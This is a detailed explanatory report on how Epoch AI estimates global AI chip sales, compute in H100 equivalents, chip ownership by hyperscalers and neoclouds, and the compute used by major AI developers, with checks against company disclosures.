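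The split affects estimated compute as well as the number of chips, because the compute a dollar buys depends on the chip. Nvidia sold China a slowed-down Hopper chip called the H20 for about $12,000 in 2024, while US rules allowed it. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so a dollar of H20 sales adds about a third as much compute as a dollar of H100 sales.

The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue shows how the last step works. Epoch AI believes that the average B200 sold for between $33,000 and $42,000, with a middle value of about $37,000:

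$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

Roughly two of that quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 198,000 of these chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. The estimate in the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table is 201,198, with a 90% confidence interval of 171,886 to 234,850 from a Monte Carlo simulation.

Price has the least direct evidence of any input, and many published prices aren't comparable. Some are for a bare chip and others are for a chip's share of a complete server, which costs about 38% more by one estimate for the H100. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, while firms such as Dell assemble the rest and buy only the chips from Nvidia. A 2023 article put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI concludes that the server premium adds little to Nvidia's revenue, and widens its price ranges to cover it.

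The Financial Times quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis in September 2024 as saying that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 for an H100. CNBC had reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 six months earlier. Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

Blackwell prices are even harder to estimate, since Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72. HSBC estimated that a rack of B200s cost $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip, and SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Up to about 18% of the rack price may count as Networking revenue, and other companies supply some of the parts. Epoch AI also estimated the price from the manufacturing cost, which it puts at about $6,400 per chip. At a gross margin of 75–80% (the share of the price left after manufacturing costs), the price would be $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI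 gave more weight to the rack prices and to a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. It calls the width of its final range "somewhat unprincipled".

### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, so the relevant revenue is in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that 65–70% of this comes from custom chips for particular customers and the rest from networking chips. That puts custom chip revenue at $8 to $8.5 billion.

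Broadcom's two main buyers of custom chips in 2024 were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom, only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue leaves about $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. The 2025 estimate assumes that custom chips made up 65% of Broadcom's $20 billion in AI revenue and that Google bought around 90% of them, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI checked this against Google's capital spending, which rose by about 75% in 2025. Applying the same growth to the 2024 figure gives $12 to $13 billion.

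There is no market price for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI adds up the costs of the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. For the TPU v6e, these total $1,600–1,900. Broadcom's margin is probably around 60% (range 50–65%). At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Epoch AI's median price for the v6e is $4,100.

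The evidence for the margin is thin. Tan said in 2024 that custom chips could earn margins close to Broadcom's overall margin, which was then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said the chips earned less than that, and an analyst at the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that they earned 45–50%. The price is 2 times the manufacturing cost at a 50% margin and 2.9 times at 65%, so for the same revenue Google would have received 43% more chips at the lower margin.

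Other price estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. One research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians. For the newer v7, the firm estimated $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000, but The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

The mix of TPU versions has an even larger effect on compute. Google doesn't publish the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In Epoch AI's January table, a v5e cost Google about $2,700 and provided 0.20 H100e, while a v6e cost $4,060 and provided 0.93, so the v6e provided three times as much compute per dollar. The v6e made up 10% of the TPUs shipped in 2024 but 27% of their compute, so moving its launch date by one quarter would change the total noticeably.

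On January 29, 2026, three weeks after the database opened, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after feedback from experts. The new version assumed that Broadcom's production lines switched faster from each TPU version to the next, with the v5e ending in 2024 and the v6e becoming dominant by early 2025. It also lowered the top of the margin range from 70% to 65%. Estimated TPU compute rose by 36%, although the number of chips rose by only 5.28% and their cost by 2.73%. Revenue and prices had hardly changed, so checking the estimates against dollars or chip numbers would have revealed little of the error.

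Isolating Google's spending by subtraction has become harder in 2026. In September, Tan told analysts that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, but unlike in 2024, no single disclosure shows how much of it to subtract.

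Estimating chip counts from revenue now takes many assumptions, as Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 shows. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter and said networking would rise from a third to about 40% of AI revenue. Epoch AI assumed Google's TPUs made up 85% of the remaining $6.42 billion and estimated 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter, with a 90% confidence interval of 261,000 to 628,000. If Google's share were 75%, the estimate would fall to about 390,000. For the third quarter, Epoch AI estimated Broadcom's TPU shipments at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e.

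### AMD

AMD reports one revenue figure for its data center products, which include both its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors. It disclosed that Instinct earned more than $5 billion of the $12.6 billion total in 2024, including more than $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI interpolates the other quarters. For 2025, Epoch AI had no annual Instinct figure and assumed that Instinct made up 25% to 53% of data center revenue, depending on the quarter. Estimated chip prices range from about $10,000 for an MI300X, which is what Microsoft reportedly pays, to $22,000–25,000 for an MI350X.

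The split of AMD's chips by model is a weak point in the estimates. The January table lists about 110,000 MI300A chips for 2024, but the best-known system built with them, the US government's El Capitan supercomputer, uses only 44,500. The table's count for the chip also peaks in the fourth quarter, although shipments declined after the third, according to Epoch AI's methodology. This has little effect on the world total because AMD accounts for less than 6% of the compute in the table.

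### Tests against what companies disclosed

In late 2025 Huang gave totals for Nvidia's sales outside China. The company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips through October 2025, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs". According to the small print on the slide, Nvidia counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two dies, so the usual count would be 3 million chips.

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error in the estimate |
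|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, through about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

Epoch AI's total for Nvidia, 6.84 million chips, is 2% below Huang's 7 million. But it overcounts older chips and undercounts newer ones, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. The estimate of total compute is therefore about 7% too low, at 10.7 million H100e against 11.6 million.

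The Blackwell error is also larger than Epoch AI's own intervals allow. The upper limits of all the Blackwell rows in the January table add up to 2.97 million chips, which is still short of 3 million. The upper limit for the total could hardly be higher than this sum, which assumes that every quarter's estimate is too low at once. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, because a chief executive would normally round a sales figure down.

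Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or missed sales of cheaper Blackwell versions, but it didn't try to settle the matter. The first explanation fits the numbers fairly well. At Epoch AI's prices, 3 million Blackwell chips would have brought in about $118 billion, $18 billion more than its model assigns to them. Taking that $18 billion from the $126 billion it assigns to Hopper leaves $108 billion, or $27,000 for each of Huang's 4 million chips. This is within Epoch AI's price ranges and consistent with "$100 billion" as a round number. However, Nvidia's own comments on the split between the two generations were fairly specific, which counts against this explanation.

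The Hopper estimate is a weaker test than its 8% error implies, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to set its prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a code bug that had made Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. Fixing the bug alone pushed the H100 and H200 count further above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which returned the count to almost its previous level. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, though Huang had also published that figure before the database opened.

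The estimate for Amazon failed a blind test. In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that "over 1.4 million" had "landed", well below the bottom of that range. The data file had no interval for these chips, only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

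Amazon's figure is ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number probably refers to early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these two problems roughly cancel out but could still add an error of about 10%. Even with that error, the total would be at most 1.54 million, far below 2 million.

You and colleagues counted 1.3 million chips at Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic and guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that the campuses had about 1.03 million chips running at the end of 2025, because the Indiana site had about 714,000 of the million that Amazon had planned for it. That is about 74% of the 1.4 million total. Counting too many chips inflated the original estimate by a factor of about 1.26, and guessing too low a share inflated it by about 1.42, which together account for the whole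 error.

Better evidence was available from Morgan Stanley, which predicted early in 2025 that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year, based on the packaging capacity reserved for Amazon. You et al. cited the prediction but judged that it looked too low by then. Epoch AI's revised figure for 2025 is about 1.1 million.

The range was also too narrow for the evidence. It allowed for an error of about 20–25% in either direction, while most intervals in the database allow for about 50%, and Epoch AI says it is least sure about Amazon. On March 23, Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million, which removed about 740,000 H100e from its total. Even a typical interval would have missed the new estimate, because its lower end would have been about 1.7 million.

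The current methodology's interval for Trainium2, 1.3 to 2.7 million chips with a central estimate of 1.9 million, does contain the true number. Epoch AI added the model behind that interval after Amazon's announcement, to show what the data center evidence implied, so the result shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

Epoch AI didn't use the revenue method for Amazon, so the Trainium2 failure is little evidence about how well the method works. But this also means that the method's chip counts have not yet been tested blind. The Nvidia comparison suggests errors of 10–15% for a generation of chips when the company comments in detail on its sales. For TPUs, the January revision of 36% is a better guide to the possible error in compute.

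### What the count leaves out

The totals include chips that have since been retired. Assuming that every chip sold before 2024 is gone gives an upper limit on how much this inflates the totals. Those chips add up to about 1.6 million H100e in the January table, or 8% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold through 2025. Many are probably still running, so the real effect is smaller.

Counts based on revenue also leave out unsold chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably hoped to sell to China. The US had also blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI divides that sum by the cost of making an H20 and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that press reports gave independently. Together the two stocks come to about 800,000 H100e, or 4% of the total sold, and the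 H200s account for most of that compute.

The database also leaves out several chip designers. Epoch AI believes their chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel had hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory that year. Microsoft has its own Maia chips, and startups such as Cerebras and Groq sell chips designed to run AI models very quickly for users.

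The 10% limit is based partly on Epoch AI's reasoning that it would hear more about an untracked company if its AI business were as large as AMD's. This reasoning is more convincing for companies that sell chips than for companies that use their own, as the Amazon error showed. The share could also grow as Broadcom delivers custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

New products can also be missing for a while. In February 2026, Epoch AI still left out Amazon's Trainium3, which had become available two months earlier, because it had too little evidence to estimate a number. It deliberately excludes gaming GPUs and other consumer chips because they are less suitable for large AI systems.

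### Checking the count against chip components

Every AI chip uses up parts that few companies can make, so a count of chips implies a certain amount of manufacturing. One stated purpose of the AI Chip Components database, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, is to check the sales estimates in this way. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025, and compares three components with the world's supply:

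- logic wafers, the round slices of silicon that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, cuts into dies
- CoWoS packaging, TSMC's process for joining dies and memory into one chip
- high-bandwidth memory, or HBM

Epoch AI starts from the chips sold in each quarter and shifts them back about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and memory, because manufacturers use the components before the chips are sold. It then adds chips made but not yet sold. Nvidia's accounts value its inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divides that value by an estimated manufacturing cost per chip, as it did for the H20s. It then multiplies the number of chips by the components in each one, allowing for dies and packages that fail.

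Epoch AI uses mostly separate evidence for the supply side. It estimates the number of wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging capacity from industry reports, and the size of the HBM market from memory makers' statements. Micron, one of three large HBM makers, put that market at about $35 billion in 2025.

In 2025, on these estimates, the four companies used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 10% of the most advanced logic wafers. The wafer figure is no use for checking the chip counts, because the companies could have made several times as many chips without running out of wafers. Packaging and memory supply do limit the counts, since counts that were much too high would imply that the companies used more of these components than the world produced. Epoch AI puts the probability that its 2025 estimates exceed world supply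 at about 5% for HBM and almost zero for CoWoS.

The check can't reveal a count that is somewhat too low. Epoch AI assigns unexplained supply to a row called "Other", which covers other companies' chips, stockpiles, unused capacity and its own mistakes. That row could easily include the memory used in the missing Blackwell chips. An extra 460,000 Blackwell chips, with an average of about 230 gigabytes of memory each at $15 per gigabyte, would have used $1.6 billion of HBM, less than 5% of the 2025 market.

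It might not have exposed the Trainium2 overcount either. The original 2025 estimate by You and colleagues was about 900,000 chips higher than the revised one. At 96 gigabytes each and the same memory price, the extra chips would have used about $1.3 billion of HBM, raising the share from 90% to about 94%.

Quarterly figures provide a stricter check. The four companies used an estimated 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The extra Trainium2 chips in those quarters would have pushed the total past 100%. But Epoch AI trusts its quarterly figures less than its annual ones, because they also depend on when it assumes each chip was made. A total above 100% in one quarter would therefore have suggested an error without proving it.

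The sales and components databases share their chip counts and some of their cost estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts. Analysts' estimates of packaging capacity are also rough, ranging from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

### The latest total and growth rate

Epoch AI estimates that the companies it tracks sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips through 2025. Its estimate was 15 million when the database opened, which The Decoder dates to January 8, 2026. The increase doesn't measure growth over a few months, because the first version included Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025, and Epoch AI later raised its TPU estimates and lowered those for Trainium2.

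The latest figure for sales growth since then is 2.5-fold a year, from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

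The growth rate allows a rough estimate of the current total. The January table lists nearly 7 million H100e sold through 2024, which leaves about 13 million for 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers sold about 21 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to around 40 million by the end of September. For a firmer number, readers can add up the rows in the database's daily download, which also shows which quarters are incomplete.

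Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter, although the headline describes growth in total capacity. The two rates therefore measure the same thing over different periods.

The older rate is probably also a little too high. Data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so their chips enter the totals all at once. Epoch AI says the effect is minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips at the time, but in its January table they account for a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Fitting the trend with and without them suggests that their sudden appearance raises the growth rate by about a tenth.

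Both rates count only rated 8-bit speed. Newer chips also have more memory and faster links, which matter a great deal when a model answers requests. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used an index that includes these features and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold.

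## Estimating who owns and who uses the chips

The sales estimates cover how many AI chips exist, but not who has them. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database credits each company with the chips it designs. The owners of Nvidia chips are harder to identify because Nvidia has many customers, often reaches them through server makers such as Dell, and rarely gives a figure for any one of them.

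To divide Nvidia's sales among its customers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers as a group. It uses analysts' estimates to split the group's share, then compares the result with each customer's capital spending.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In late 2024 and the first half of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about 50% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean those companies except Meta, which doesn't rent out computing power. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five. With Meta included, the earlier share would have been about 60%, so the top five's share fell.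 Epoch AI uses 53% for the January quarter.

These percentages are useful only if they include chips that hyperscalers bought through server makers, and Epoch AI assumes they do. Nvidia's annual report describes how the company estimates sales to indirect customers, and so much of its hardware passes through intermediaries that direct purchases alone could hardly reach 50%.

Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI turns Omdia's counts into revenue shares, takes rounded averages of the two sources, and divides by 0.88, because data center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue then becomes about 21% of data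 center revenue.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% |

The 2024 shares are rough estimates. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold. Omdia's count for Meta is only 8% of that total. Meta never confirmed that it had carried out its plan.

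Epoch AI had no comparable analysts' estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the older shares. Capital spending is a rough check because it also pays for land, buildings and ordinary servers. It works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. If Meta had still bought 11% of Nvidia's output in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when AI was pushing that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. But when it estimated chip purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than the shares it adopted.

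Epoch AI's explanation of its changes to Amazon's and Google's shares is slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI says it moved Amazon up one point and Google down one, because Bloomberg's latest figures favored Amazon, and then added about two points to each to match Nvidia's 50%. That gives 11% for Amazon and 9% for Google, but the summary lists about 9% for both. With Amazon and Google at 9% each, the four cloud companies total 46–47%, slightly below Nvidia's 50%. The spreadsheet that accompanies the methodology is the better source for exact shares.

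The evidence is thinnest for Oracle, with only a single Omdia estimate for 2024. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's in 2025, and it said that the "vast majority" went on computing equipment because it leases its buildings. Epoch AI therefore put Oracle's share somewhat above half of Meta's. A share of 7–8% would mean that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 H100e were running at its Abilene site by September, a plausible proportion for its largest project.

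### The hyperscaler discount

Large buyers probably pay less per chip, so a hyperscaler that accounts for 21% of the revenue should have slightly more than 21% of the chips. SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers paid 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies did.

Suppose hyperscalers buy a share h of all the chips at a discount d from the full price. The average price across all customers is then (1 − hd) times the full price, while hyperscalers pay (1 − d) times the full price. Dividing one by the other gives the number of chips a hyperscaler gets per dollar, compared with the average:

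Correction factor = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

For h = 50% and d = 5%, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026. For d = 10%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to 21.6% to 22.2% of the chips. Epoch AI applies this range to every hyperscaler.

h is a share of chips, while Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue. If hyperscalers account for half the revenue and get a 10% discount, they buy 52.6% of the chips and the factor is 1.053, so using 50% for h makes almost no difference. The whole correction is also small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. Raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% increased its estimated purchases by 18%.

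### CoreWeave, a better-documented owner

Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI are known as neoclouds, and the largest is CoreWeave. It filed to sell shares to the public in March 2025, and the filing gave both the number of its chips and its power capacity. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. It therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 MW in 2024:

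290,000,000 W ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 W per chip

Epoch AI believes nearly all of these chips were H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave had not yet installed any Blackwells. Each chip is rated at 700 W, and the rest of the 1,472 W powers the surrounding servers and network. Epoch AI's data center research independently gives 1,454 W per chip, based on a server draw of 1,275 W plus 14% for other equipment.

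For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose by 60, 50, 120 and 260 MW in successive quarters. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and installed them up to three months after Nvidia recorded the sale. It also assumes 2,080 W per B200 and 2,258 W per B300. The exact mix of Blackwells has little effect on the estimated number of chips, since the 260 MW added in the last quarter would power 125,000 B200s or 115,000 B300s.

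Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 chips in operation at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. It checked this estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. If older chips rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and customers rent 80% of them at any time, CoreWeave would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, which is close to the $5.1 billion it reported. Different assumptions about prices or occupancy would have weakened the match.

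The second check, against Abilene, is less convincing. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had about 510,000 H100e on 590 MW in March 2026, or 864 per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100e, which is below the interval. Abilene runs on Blackwells, which provide more computing power per watt than the Hoppers that made up about half of CoreWeave's fleet, so its ratio should be higher than CoreWeave's 919. Epoch AI's July figures for Abilene give 1,237 per megawatt. Using that ratio for everything CoreWeave added in 2025, and 1,472 W per chip for the older capacity, gives about 850,000 H100e. This is an upper limit because some of the 2025 chips were still Hoppers, and the estimate of 781,000 is below it.

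Epoch AI also adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, which brings the total to about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e. It gives the number of uninstalled chips as 79,000, but the total rises by only 23,000 chips, or 71,000 H100e, so the 79,000 may be a figure in H100e.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
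| CoreWeave, in operation | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 | 1.06 |
| Google's TPUs | 3.74 million | 3.08–4.54 million | 1.47 |
| Meta's Nvidia chips | 1.84 million | 1.43–2.38 million | 1.66 |
| Google's Nvidia chips | 1.24 million | 0.96–1.59 million | 1.66 |

CoreWeave's disclosures justify a narrower interval than Meta's, but probably not one this narrow. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power draw of Blackwells, but assumes that CoreWeave's 850 MW is IT power and that its purchases follow Nvidia's overall mix.

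The intervals for different hyperscalers share some of their error. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, every customer has fewer. Meta's and Google's intervals for Nvidia chips overlap, but that alone doesn't make it plausible that Google has more than Meta, because Meta's share is probably larger whatever the total.

Meta's own figure allows a rare outside check on Epoch AI's estimates. Meta expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Meta's Nvidia chips were equivalent to 603,000 H100s on that date, with an interval of 448,000 to 804,000. The match is encouraging, although Meta's figure was a forecast.

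### What counts as ownership

Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally, to show which companies control the chips, and advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets. The database assigns a site with several owners to one company. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, but the database attributes all of it to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta's planned Hyperion site will also have joint owners. The database doesn't record whether owners have pledged their chips as security for loans.

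Rented chips count for the cloud company that rents them out, even when the renter is a hyperscaler. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and passes them on to its own customers, and Meta has signed large contracts with CoreWeave and Google. A hyperscaler can therefore control somewhat more compute than it owns.

It is becoming harder to tell whether a company owns or rents its chips. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to start owning TPUs directly in 2026, because Broadcom reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic and spoke of supplying it with 1 GW that year. That would be about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the same gigawatt as part of Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud. Counting those chips as Anthropic's rather than Google's would change both companies' totals by more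 than CoreWeave's entire fleet.

For AMD's chips, Epoch AI relies mostly on Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024 and Microsoft 30%. Epoch AI treats these shares as high and uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share in 2025. Like the sales database, this one leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft designed themselves, which Epoch AI considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's.

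Google has the largest total, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. One row combines Chinese companies, and another covers chips smuggled into China.

### The "Other" category

About a quarter of the compute Nvidia has sold belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so this share is more than 3 million H100e. Neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may own most of it. Other owners include government laboratories and companies that run their own AI servers. The chart's "Other" category also includes Tesla, which reported having 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

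Nvidia says "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. The term covers projects that governments outside the United States support to build their own AI capacity. Epoch AI finds that companies, often neoclouds, own most of these projects, so adding sovereign AI chips to the neocloud total would count many chips twice.

Because "Other" is what remains after subtraction, errors in the other rows also affect it. If Microsoft's true share of Nvidia's sales is 18% and not 21%, the row for "Other" is 3 percentage points too small. The row's size also doesn't show how many companies are in it, which matters to anyone using the database to measure concentration.

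Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by named owner or operator and sorts them into deployed, installing and announced. Like Epoch AI, it avoids counting rented chips twice. Because it covers only Nvidia, it misses most of Google's compute. Its stated unit for Blackwells is "GPU dies", but its example of 72 to a rack is the number of chips, not dies.

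### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the owners database because they rent their chips. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. Use of the chips passed from one AI developer to another, but SpaceX still owned them, so the owners database shows no change.

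The AI Chip Users database fills this gap for five developers. It counts the compute that each one rents or that its parent company allots to it, whether or not the chips are busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
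| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its compute is concentrated at two sites whose size SpaceX has largely disclosed. Epoch AI's methodology now gives it 635,000 H100e, up from 615,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. The newer model assigns a one-in-three chance that part of an extension to Colossus 2 was already running.

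These figures are not directly comparable with those in the owners database, which counts chips from the time of sale. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes between 1.5 and 6 months. On that basis, about 69% of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: power and spending

OpenAI has published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips much as it does for CoreWeave, assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. After small adjustments for rounding and similar errors, Epoch AI uses a total of about 1.95 GW. That would power 1.3 million H100e if the chips were all Hoppers and 2.4 million if they were all Blackwells. The estimated mix gives 1.74 million.

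OpenAI's interval is much wider than CoreWeave's, although the method is similar. For OpenAI, Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads, which would reduce the IT power by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. It also varies the power that servers need beyond their chips, for every type of chip. For CoreWeave, it assumes the reported capacity is IT power and varies the extra server power only for Blackwells.

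The other method starts from spending. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year and divides by a plausible rental price, which gives 1.64 million H100e. This agrees with the power-based estimate, and because the two use separate sources, the agreement is good evidence for the 2025 figure. The methods agree less well for 2024, where spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power-based figure because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the exact date.

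For Anthropic at the end of 2024, spending is the main evidence. Its cloud bill was reportedly $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Since spending was growing throughout, Epoch AI estimates a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the turn of the year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

Using the 2024 bill without that adjustment would have given 146,000.

The main source for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors, which put the figure at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and assumes that about half of this capacity powered Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less compute per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips. On this basis, it estimates Anthropic's compute at 1.19 million H100e.

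The spending reports suggest a lower figure. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but by the memo's figure it had 74% as much power. Taking 42% of OpenAI's spending-based estimate would give Anthropic about 690,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of its interval. But the two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e alone, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. Anthropic's cheaper chips, and spending that rose late in the year, could explain much of the difference between its shares of spending and power. Given the capacity at these sites, a figure near 690,000 is unlikely, but the median could still be somewhat high.

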